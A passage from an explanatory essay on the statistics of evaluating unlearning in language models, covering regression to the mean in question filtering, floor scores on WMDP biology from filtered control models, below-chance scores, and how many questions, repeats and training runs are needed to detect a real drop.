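The same problem can arise when researchers try many settings. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, filters questions using all 24 orders of the answer options, then tries 16 combinations of settings. It discards combinations that reduce accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions to 99% or less, and reports the lowest WMDP biology score among the rest. *AbsTopK* (2025) also reports the strongest unlearning result that keeps MMLU accuracy above 99%. Much of the difference between settings may be real, because some suppress more features or suppress them more strongly. Luck matters most when several settings are almost equally effective.

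Stopping as soon as the score is low enough can have a similar effect. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) stops unlearning once the forget score reaches 33%, the chance level on its three-option questions. This allows a fair comparison of how different methods affect the model's other knowledge. But the 33% score would be weak evidence of complete removal, because a chance dip could have triggered the stop.

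### Why the highest-scoring topics seem to lose the most

Regression to the mean also links the base model's score to the size of the drop, because a lucky guess on the first test raises both by the same amount.

Suppose a developer divides 1,000 forget questions into 20 topics of 50 questions each. On every topic, the base model knows 10 answers and guesses on the other 40. Its expected score is 40%, but by luck it will score 50% on some topics and 30% on others. If the model then retakes the test with its knowledge intact and guesses afresh, its expected score on every topic is still 40%. Its scores will therefore appear to fall by ten points on average on the topics that started at 50%, and to rise by ten on those that started at 30%. The model knew all the topics equally well and forgot none of them, but the developer might conclude that the method works best on topics the model knows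 well.

If nothing is removed, and the errors on the two tests are independent and equally large, the correlation between the first score and the drop is

√((1 − *r*)/2),

where *r* is the reliability of the scores. In this example, the differences between topics are pure luck, so the reliability is zero and the correlation is about 0.71. Even with a reliability of 0.8, it would be 0.32.

Regression to the mean can also hide real differences. Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on real facts such as the capitals of countries, and again found rare facts easier to unlearn than common ones. If a model scores higher on common facts before unlearning, regression to the mean could obscure this pattern by making the drops on high-scoring facts look larger. Krishnan and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping facts by how often they appeared in the training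 data, which doesn't depend on lucky answers.

### How to separate choosing from measuring

Developers can avoid these errors by choosing questions and checkpoints using one set of results and reporting another. When filtering questions, they can use one set of prompts to choose them, then test both the base and unlearned models with different wording and option orders. The table applies this to the earlier example of a base model that scores 40%, assuming each change of prompt or weights produces fresh guesses.

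| Questions and baseline | Before | After, if nothing is removed | After, if everything is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| The 40 answered correctly, with the original result as baseline | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |
| The same 40, with a new baseline from different prompts | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% |

With the new baseline, the drop is zero if nothing is removed and 37.5 points if everything is. The original baseline would also exaggerate the effect of complete removal, showing a 75-point drop. If the developer can't create new prompts, they can apply the same filter to a sham control to measure how much of the drop happens without removal. Using all 100 questions avoids the problem, although complete removal then produces a drop of only 15 points.

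Repeated measurement, which Lord recommended, also helps if the developer averages scores over several orders of the answer options. When Farrell and colleagues suppressed a single feature, the model now got one question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Testing in only one order could therefore make a fact look completely forgotten or completely intact when neither was true. Using all 24 orders takes a lot of computation, but four are enough to put the correct answer in each position once, which cancels out a fixed preference for one letter. The developer should still use different prompts for choosing questions and for measuring, because averaging reduces regression to the mean without removing it.

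A developer can choose the checkpoint with the lowest score on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the expected score on the new questions would be the true 28%. Sondej and Yang use 20% of their questions to develop their method and report results only on the other 80%. This protects against tuning the method to the test, but they had already filtered all the questions using the base model's answers, which could still introduce some regression to the mean.

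Another solution is to choose the checkpoint without looking at forget scores. *DUSK* (2025) stops unlearning the first time a score for knowledge the model should keep falls below 70. Wei and colleagues use the last checkpoint at which more than 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts are unchanged, if there is one. A developer with only 408 forget questions may prefer such a rule because it leaves all of them for the final measurement.

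## What would a model that never learned the material score?

A test's floor is the score that a model without the targeted knowledge would get. The examples so far have assumed a floor of 25% for four-option questions, but the floor on a real test may be much higher, because the options contain clues and because knowledge that nobody wants to remove can help rule some of them out. If a developer assumes a floor of 25% when it is really 40%, an unlearned model that scores 40% will seem to have kept a good deal of the targeted knowledge when it has kept none.

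### Clues in the answer options

On WMDP's biology questions, the right answer is often the longest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Farrell and colleagues got 42%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. They also found that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time, and that the small model gemma-2b-it tends to choose them wherever they appear.

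Farrell and colleagues then removed the questions from the prompt and left only the options. Of the 172 questions that had passed their strict filter, gemma-2b-it still got 39 right in all 24 orderings of the options, and 72 right in at least 20. Almost a quarter of the answers that had seemed the strongest evidence of knowledge could therefore have come from the options alone.

The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. Sondej and Yang cite a question from WMDP's cybersecurity section about the purpose of a setting called "-max_len" in a software testing tool. A reader could guess the right answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input, without having heard of the tool.

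Researchers can measure clues in the answer options by showing a model the options without the question, as Farrell and colleagues did. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four models on three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP was released, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. All three models chose the right option on 405 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers call the 405 "shortcut questions" and use the other 868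 as a more robust version of the test.

### Training a model without the material

The most direct way to estimate the floor is to test a never-trained control, a comparable model trained without the material to be removed. O'Brien and colleagues built several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They used another AI model to extract technical terms from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers, and kept a list of 6,178. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter was identical in the main phase. In the final phase, they used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that appeared harmless, so the weak filter removed only about 5%. They also trained a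 model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text. The table shows how the three models scored on WMDP's biology questions.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The strong filter's scores on the two groups of questions imply an overall score of 39.3%, which doesn't match the reported one, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

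The filtered models scored about 15 points above nominal chance although they had been trained on little or none of the hazardous material. Corrected for guessing, their scores would imply that they knew about a fifth of the answers, compared with 37% for the unfiltered model. Even on the 868 remaining questions, both filtered models scored more than five standard errors above 25%.

A filtered model might also score lower because the filter removed practice material for multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed close to ten points, so lack of practice explains little of the difference.

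The filtered models seem to get much of their remaining score by comparing the answer options. They scored between 24% and 27% when the researchers had them rate each answer without seeing the others.

A floor near 40% changes how some published results should be interpreted. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that its unlearning method lowered biology scores from 64.8% to 37.8% for Qwen3-8B, from 60.9% to 39.0% for Gemma-3-4B, and from 58.6% to 39.8% for Phi-4-mini. If the floor is 25%, the three models kept between a third and almost half of their lead over guessing. If it is about 40%, the scores are not evidence that any hazardous knowledge remains. Nobody has trained versions of these models without the material, so the correct floor is unknown.

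### Why did scores fall most on the shortcut questions?

Both filters lowered scores more on the shortcut questions than on the others. The strong filter lowered them by 24 points on the shortcut questions and 8.5 on the others, and the weak filter by 16.5 and 9.3. Shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test, but they account for 57% of the strong filter's total effect and 45% of the weak filter's. These larger drops suggest that clues in the wording are not enough to answer the shortcut questions, because if they were, a model that knew less biology should do almost as well on them.

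The likely reason is that choosing the right option without the question often takes knowledge of the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote while answering from the options alone. Some of it was superficial, such as picking the number that looked "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements, or inferred the question. On a test of grade-school science, when a model tried to infer the question and chose the right option, its inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this reasoning passed three standard consistency checks.

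One of the shortcut questions in WMDP asks what a particular enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The right option is the longest of the four and the only one that describes how an influenza virus copies its genes, so a model could choose it for its length or because it knows some virology. Filtering would make the question harder to answer from knowledge, but a model could still pick the longest option. The scores are consistent with a mixture of knowledge and shortcuts, since the filtered models no longer answered many of the shortcut questions correctly but still got about half of them right.

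The shortcut questions are also easier in general. The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on them than on the rest, so its score on them could fall further. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 89% on them and 65% on the rest.

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers the floor from 40% to about 34%. But it also discards the questions on which filtering made the most difference, and so some of the best evidence of removal. *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a finer test, in which three strong models see only the answer options, choose one, and guess the hidden question. The test flags a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question. This would keep questions that the models answered by working out what was being asked.

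### How accurate is a floor from a filtered model?

A filtered model's score is an estimate of the floor, and it may be too high because filters miss documents. The term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but nearly all of those were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The list may miss a web page that explains the same facts using fewer than two of the listed terms. Any hazardous knowledge the model learned from missed documents raises its score. A developer who used that score as the floor could then announce complete removal even though the unlearned model still had as much hazardous knowledge as the filtered one.

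The estimate could also be too low, because an overly broad filter removes harmless biology that helps a model rule out wrong options. The strong filter lowered the average MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it almost unchanged at 44.8%. The weakly filtered model also scored almost eight points higher on the shortcut questions, possibly because the weak filter's classifier let harmless biology back in. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, suggests in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is the more common problem, because removing so much text had only small side effects.

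Chance affects the estimate too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the reference for correct forgetting as a distribution of models retrained without the data, because randomness in training makes each run produce a slightly different model. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of strong and weak filtering in the two phases of training. Their models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the 868 questions, so a floor based on any one of them could easily be off by a point or two.

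A larger problem is that the control has to match the base model in everything except the removed knowledge. Always choosing the longest option would have beaten both filtered models on the full test, so they were far from using every clue in the answer options. A more capable model with the same gap in its knowledge might use more of these clues and score higher. Developers of large models will rarely have a matching control, because even these fairly small ones each took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips. If they use a smaller model's score as the baseline instead, it is likely to be too low.

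The floor may even rise when a model is trained on false information. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors about hazardous biology, hoping to make them more ignorant, but scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the answer options. If so, two models with no correct knowledge of the material can have different floors because one was trained on more text that resembles it.

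### Cheaper estimates and their errors

Options-only prompts take very little compute, and a developer can run them on the base model itself. Their main fault is that a model can also use real knowledge to choose among the options, which makes the floor look too high. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues tested would put the floor for WMDP biology at 50–55%, about what the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored when it could see the questions. With that floor, the unfiltered model would have had no hazardous knowledge to lose, yet filtering lowered its score by about 12 points. Options-only prompts can also make the floor look too low, because they miss clues like "-max_len" that depend on reading the question.

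The score a model gets from the answer options alone depends heavily on the model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. Ovcharov removed the questions it answered correctly too often this way, and its score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on them from the options alone. WMDP's 868 remaining questions may likewise contain clues that stronger models could use. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to flag shortcuts must have scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on those 868 from the options alone, but these figures are biased downwards because the researchers had removed every question that all three got right.

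A model that favors one answer letter can also appear to be using clues. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on Ovcharov's remaining questions because it answered A 92% of the time and A was the correct answer to 29% of them. Ovcharov therefore calculates the score that each model's letter preferences would produce alone and subtracts it from the model's actual score.

Some tests hardly have this problem. In a set of Swiss law exam questions, each answer option just lists numbered statements from the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when shown only the options, slightly below nominal chance. Developers who write their own forget questions could use this format to bring the floor closer to 25%, although a model could still rule out some statements using knowledge it was meant to keep.

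Another possible control is a model older than the material. It can't have learned about events after its training data were collected, so it is a useful control when the removed material is recent news. It is much less useful for hazardous biology, which scientists have been publishing for decades. Older models also tend to be weaker. Ovcharov tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the judges' exam was published, and it scored 26.3% when given only the answer options. Newer models could do better because they were trained on the exam, or only because they are better at using clues. An older model's score therefore probably underestimates a newer model's floor.

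Invented facts come closest to solving the problem. In a benchmark called TOFU, researchers train a model on facts about 200 made-up authors and then try to remove some of them. *Leak@k* (2025) uses a version in which the goal is to remove the facts about 20 authors and keep those about the other 180. The model from before this training was never exposed to any of the facts, so it serves as a never-trained control without further training.

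However, TOFU's control gives the floor only for questions about its invented authors. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) distinguishes removing particular memorised items, as in TOFU, from removing a whole capability, as in WMDP. It also finds that training on TOFU's facts made models substantially worse at following instructions. The control therefore differs from the base model in more than the invented facts, and a model damaged this way may also be worse at using clues.

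### What does a score below the floor mean?

Many unlearning studies treat a lower score as better. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, takes lower accuracy on WMDP as a sign of more successful forgetting. Research on image classifiers has used a different standard. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) compares each method with a model retrained without the data, and counts the closest result as the best. Scoring ten points below the retrained model is then as bad as scoring ten points above it. This standard especially suits privacy requests, where the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data.

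A low score on hazardous knowledge is harmless in itself, but it isn't evidence of deeper removal. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 31.2%, at least eight points below the filtered models. Zephyr-7B is about the same size as those models and scored higher than the unfiltered one before unlearning, so it is unlikely that it would score lower than the filtered models if it had never learned the material. A model that had lost only hazardous knowledge could still use clues, such as one option being longer than the rest. So part of RMU's effect was probably damage to how the model handles biology questions, including its use of such clues.

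O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with a version of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the 868 questions. The researchers then trained all of them on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology score, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. It had therefore kept more of the knowledge than the filtered models, despite its lower initial score.

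Some scores fall below both the floor and nominal chance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that one combination of methods lowered a model's score from 64.0% to 22.8% on a reduced set of WMDP biology questions. The gap between 22.8% and 25% is probably noise, since a guessing model's score would have a standard error of 3.6 points on 144 questions, the number that Sondej and Yang kept in their reduced set. Further training on related questions raised the score only to 26.4%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. But the score doesn't show that this model has forgotten more than a model at the floor, which already has none of the targeted knowledge.

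If a score is too far below 25% to be explained by chance, the model's choices must be related to the right answers. The model may be identifying right answers and avoiding them, which could happen if an unlearning method penalised correct answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

The model may also follow a clue in the wrong direction. If the longest option is right on 46% of questions, one of the other three is right on the remaining 54%. A model that never chose the longest option and guessed among the other three would score 18% without knowing any biology.

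The choice of questions can have the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% in Ovcharov's study without any unlearning, because Ovcharov had removed the questions it was good at. In another set, Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.8% when shown only the options. Ovcharov considers such a low score as exploitable as a high one, since someone could reverse the model's choices. With four options, though, rejecting the model's choice and guessing among the other three would raise the score only to 27.7%. An attacker would gain more if they could also see how the model ranked the remaining options.

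### The comparison with feigned memory loss

Psychologists use scores below chance to detect people who fake memory loss. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes the test for suspects who say they can't remember a crime. The examiner writes questions about details that only the culprit and the police could know, each with one right and one wrong answer that seem equally plausible. Someone who has really forgotten should get about half of them right. Someone who gets far fewer right must be avoiding the right answers, which requires remembering them.

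In one case, a man accused of killing his girlfriend said he had no memory of it. Examiners wrote 25 two-choice questions and first gave them to ten forensic psychologists, who picked the more plausible answer to each. The examiners dropped five questions because one answer was more plausible than the other. The panel served the same purpose as a never-trained control by showing how people without the memory would answer.

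The suspect got 14 of the remaining 20 questions wrong. Someone who guessed would do at least that badly about 5.8% of the time. Jelicic concludes from this that there was less than a 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, but that is a different probability, which also depends on the other evidence, including a high score on a questionnaire that detects invented symptoms. The result also narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level, so the test alone would have been weak evidence.

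The same reasoning applies to an unlearned model only if a model without the knowledge would be as likely to pick each wrong option as the right one. WMDP's biology questions don't meet this condition, as the longest-answer strategy shows. A developer who finds a score well below 25% should check whether the model avoids long options or favours certain answer letters before concluding that it still recognises the right answers.

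Jelicic also warns that a suspect with genuine amnesia can score above chance after learning details of the crime from the press or a lawyer. Similarly, knowing general biology can help a model score above chance on WMDP even if it has none of the targeted knowledge.

The test also misses many people who fake an impairment. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) point out in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial share of these people deliberately answer at random, which gives them the same score as someone with a real impairment. Likewise, a model that scores exactly at the floor may still store the knowledge.

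## How many questions does it take to detect a real drop?

A developer who compares two test scores can mistake noise for a drop, or miss a real drop because the test was too short. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed depends mainly on how much the base model knew. If it scored 60%, a few dozen questions can be enough to detect complete removal, but if it scored 30%, the developer may need more than a thousand.

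### Four sources of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Wang counts prompt wording and the random seed used in training as further sources of prediction noise. In an unlearning run, the seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the texts. For unlearning, listing these sources separately helps because each needs a different remedy.

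| Source of noise | Why the score could have been different | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Another equally good set would have been slightly easier or harder | More questions |
| Answers | A model that samples its answers may answer differently next time | More answers per question, or more questions |
| Wording | Another phrasing or order of options would change some answers | Several versions of each prompt |
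| Unlearning run | Another seed would have produced a different unlearned model | More unlearning runs |

Data noise matters only if the questions are a sample of a larger body of knowledge. If a privacy request lists 20 facts and the test covers all 20, no other questions could have been drawn. WMDP's biology questions are a sample of a much larger body of hazardous knowledge, so their data noise counts in full. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, for basing its error margins on repeated runs of the same tasks, which leaves out data noise.

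### Comparing the models question by question

Because both models answer the same questions, a developer can compare their results on each question. Suppose a base model scores 40% on 200 four-option questions, which means that it knows 40 answers and guesses another 40 correctly. Unlearning then removes all the knowledge, and the unlearned model guesses afresh on every question. The expected results are:

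| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

On 110 questions, the result did not change. The other 90 are discordant, meaning that only one of the two models answered them correctly. If nothing but the guesses had changed, a discordant question would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the 90 would split roughly evenly. Here, 60 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each discordant question were a fair coin toss. That probability is about 0.2%, so the drop is very unlikely to be noise.

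McNemar's test doesn't give a margin of error for the size of the drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired standard error for this, calculated from the drop on each question. Each drop is 1, 0 or −1, and the variance of the drops is the share of discordant questions minus the square of the mean drop. In the example, that is 0.45 − 0.15², or 0.4275. Dividing by the 200 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point mean drop is about 6 to 24 points.

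Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because two models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing doesn't help in this example because the unlearned model is guessing on every question, so its results are unrelated to the base model's. Analyzing the two scores separately would give the same standard error.

The benefit is large if the unlearned model repeats the base model's guesses. In that case, 30 questions go from right to wrong and none go the other way. The mean drop is still 15 points, but the standard error falls to 2.5. Both cases produce the same before and after accuracy scores, so a reader who sees only the scores can't work out how precise the estimated drop is. Developers should also publish the number of questions that changed in each direction.

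A popular shortcut, using the standard error of one model's score as the standard error of the difference, can mislead here. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that the two were usually close. In the example, the shortcut gives 3.5 points, but the correct figure with fresh guesses is 4.6. The shortcut works for ordinary models with similar scores because they succeed on similar questions, but a model that has lost its knowledge of the subject no longer succeeds on similar questions to the original model.

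### How many questions are enough?

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*².

The drop to be detected is *δ*. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the chosen error rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The variance of the true drops across questions is *ω*². The two *σ*² terms measure how much each model's result on a single question varies between attempts, and *K* is the number of times each model answers each question.

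Suppose a base model scores 30% on four-option questions and then loses everything it knew. It knew roughly 6.7% of the answers, so *ω*² is 0.035. It guessed on the remaining 93.3%, and each guess has a variance of 0.1875, so *σ*²_A is 0.175. The unlearned model guesses on every question, so *σ*²_B is 0.1875. With one answer per question, the three terms add up to 0.3975. The drop is 0.05, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.3975/0.0025, or about 1,248 questions.

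The table gives the result for other starting scores. The last column applies if the unlearned model repeats every guess the base model made.

| Base model's score | Knowledge removed | Drop (points) | Questions needed, fresh guesses | Questions needed, repeated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 35 | 28 | 15 |
| 50% | All | 25 | 55 | 24 |
| 40% | All | 15 | 150 | 45 |
| 35% | All | 10 | 326 | 71 |
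| 30% | All | 5 | 1,248 | 150 |
| 30% | Half | 2.5 | 4,702 | 307 |

If the model guesses afresh on each test, the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. If the model repeats its earlier guesses, the number grows only in rough inverse proportion to the drop, because only lost knowledge then makes a question's result differ between the two tests.

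Most unlearned models probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A small pilot test gives the share of discordant questions, *d*. With one answer per question, the formula then becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

If 20% of the questions are discordant, for example, detecting a five-point drop takes about 620 questions.

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the formula treats the mean drop as normally distributed, which Wang considers safe above about 100 questions. On shorter tests, developers should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. It can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant questions, even if they all change in the same direction. Using the exact test adds seven or eight questions to every number in the last column.

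Whether WMDP's sections have enough questions to detect a drop depends on the base model's score. With fresh guesses, the 1,273 biology questions are just enough to detect complete removal from a base model that scores 30%. The 408 chemistry questions are enough only if the base model scores about 34% or more. These figures assume a floor of 25%, and a higher floor would require more questions because the score would have less room to fall. They apply only to detecting a loss, and showing that no knowledge remains takes a different kind of test.

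A test with too few questions also exaggerates the drops it detects. Suppose a developer uses only 100 questions for the base model that scores 30%. The standard error is 6.3 points, so the test would detect complete removal only about 12% of the time. An observed drop would have to exceed 12 points to be significant, so every significant drop would overstate the true five-point loss more than twofold. If many researchers ran such tests and published only the significant results, the drops in the literature would all be exaggerated.

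### Asking each question more than once

Developers can't always write more questions, especially on hazardous subjects that require experts, but they can ask the existing ones several times. For the base model that scores 30%, prediction noise makes up 0.3625 of the total variance of 0.3975, or 91%. If both models guess afresh each time, then by Miller's formula, four answers per question reduce the number of questions needed from 1,248 to 395, and ten reduce it to 224. Repetition can't reduce it below about 110, because data noise remains.

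New questions are still better where they are available. Asking 395 questions four times each takes 1,580 answers from each model, compared with 1,248 when asking each question once.

Wang found large gains from repetition in ordinary model comparisons too. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. Without pairing or repetition, two models that each solve about half of them have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing while averaging over many answers reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

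Repeating questions doesn't help if the model always picks its most probable answer. Miller warns developers against removing randomness in this way to make scores look more stable. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If it always picks the more probable answer, it gets a question right whenever that chance is above 50% and wrong otherwise. This turns all the prediction noise into data noise, which repetition cannot reduce, and triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

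Reordering the answer options can help with such a model, depending on how it guesses. It removes the noise from a fixed preference for one letter once the correct answer has appeared in every position, but it doesn't reduce the noise from always picking the longest option.

Open questions, which the model answers in its own words, avoid most of the problem because lucky guesses are rare. If a base model can state 6.7% of the answers and unlearning removes them all, about 120 open questions are enough to detect the drop, even with the exact test, compared with ten times as many four-option questions. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a model may recognise a right answer that it can't produce.

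### Several questions about the same fact

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but test writers often produce several questions about the same fact or passage. If unlearning removes the fact, the model may fail all of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such links. In his figures for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering by passage raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rises only from 0.46 to 0.51.

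When every fact has the same number of questions, *m*, and the drops on questions about the same fact have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the mean drop is multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 100 facts, four questions about each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. The 400 questions then give only as much precision as 160 independent ones. If all four questions about a fact always changed together, the 400 questions would give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

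This problem affects the test that Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They took claims from scientific papers and generated eight questions about each, in four formats, including multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. Their medical set covers 127 claims from 78 papers, so it contains far fewer independent facts than questions. The main results tables have no standard errors.

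Some of Paul and colleagues' conclusions are safe anyway. They divided the questions about each claim into two sets, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. In one experiment on 170 computer science claims, the share of exactly correct answers on the unlearned set fell from 94.2% to 58.2%. This 36-point drop is far too large to be noise, even if the sample is counted as 170 claims rather than as individual questions. On the other set, the share fell from 89.2% to 88.2%, a net change of about six questions. We can't tell whether that drop is real without the number of discordant questions. Either way, such a small drop supports their conclusion that the model had mostly stopped answering particular questions rather than lost the claims behind them.

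Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) do allow for clustering in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*. They compared two ways of removing facts about made-up authors from GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. One used only the examples listed for removal, and the other also used related training examples that might help the model reconstruct the facts. They asked four new questions about each of 184 facts, for a total of 736. After the first method, the model still revealed the answer on 75.7% of the questions, compared with 62.1% after the second, a difference of 13.6 percentage points.

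The researchers calculated a 95% interval of 9.0 to 18.3 points by repeatedly drawing whole facts at random, each with all four of its questions, and recomputing the difference. They also ran McNemar's test, treating the 736 questions as independent, and got a p-value of about 6 in 10 billion. That result implies that roughly 260 questions were answered correctly in only one of the two tests. Based on that number, ignoring the grouping of questions by fact would have made the interval only about a tenth narrower. The grouping therefore made little difference here, although the researchers could not have known that without checking.

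### Variation between unlearning runs

All these results from Khan and colleagues come from a single training seed. The interval describes the difference between two particular models, and rerunning both methods with another seed could produce a larger or smaller difference. The researchers acknowledge this and don't present their interval as a measure of variation between seeds.

More questions can't fill this gap. As Wang explains, the randomness in sampled answers affects each question separately, so it averages out over a long test. A training seed affects the whole model, and may push its results on many questions in the same direction. If the true drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of *τ*, and *v* is the variance of the question-level drops, the standard error of the method's average drop, estimated from one run, is

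√(*τ*² + *v*/*n*).

Suppose *τ* is three points and the base model scores 30%. On 1,248 questions, the standard error from questions and answers is 1.8 points and the total standard error is 3.5. Adding questions could not bring the total below three points, so a five-point drop in one run would always be less than two standard errors from zero.

The size of *τ* differs between tests, so it has to be measured. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. Significant differences were more common than chance would explain on NQ, a question-answering test, but less common on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

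Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, so the margin of error has to be wider. If three runs have an average drop of five points and a standard deviation of three, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 4.30 and the 95% margin is ±7.5 points, so the drop could still be zero. With five runs and the same average and standard deviation, the margin would be ±3.7 points, and the drop would be statistically significant.

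How many runs are needed depends on the claim. A company that releases one unlearned model has to show that this model lost the knowledge. One run with enough questions is sufficient, unless the company picked the model from several because it scored low. A researcher who claims that a method works is predicting the results of future runs, so they have to show that the result repeats.

### The K-Bench protocol

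In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plan for noise more carefully than most unlearning studies do. They train a model on the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of invented people, or store these details where the model can look them up. They then apply an unlearning method and run the model as an agent that reasons in steps and uses search tools. A query counts as a leak if the correct answer, such as a person's birth date, appears anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its reasoning and search results.

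Yu and colleagues chose their statistical tests before running the experiments. In the main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, they used 200 queries on each of three seeds, which gave 600 pairs of results, one with the unlearning method and one without. They applied the exact McNemar test to the pooled pairs and corrected for the number of methods tested. Without a correction, a researcher who tested 20 useless methods at the 5% level would expect one of them to look effective. With 600 pairs, Yu and colleagues expected to detect a 30% relative fall in the leak rate more than 95% of the time, if the paired results had a correlation of 0.7.

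The 600 pairs are independent only if each seed uses new queries. If the three seeds repeat the same 200 queries, the results form 200 clusters of three, and Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions. The repeats would add little information because the agent always picks its most probable next word. When the researchers ran 36 of their test conditions twice, the leak rate typically changed by only half a point. If all three answers to each query were identical, the correct standard error would be 1.7 times the pooled one.

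The largest effects would be easy to detect. A method that scrambles the person's name before the model reads it reduced the leak rate from 68.2% to 0.3%. With only 200 queries and no correlation between the paired results, a test would detect even a 30% relative fall from 68.2% about 99% of the time.

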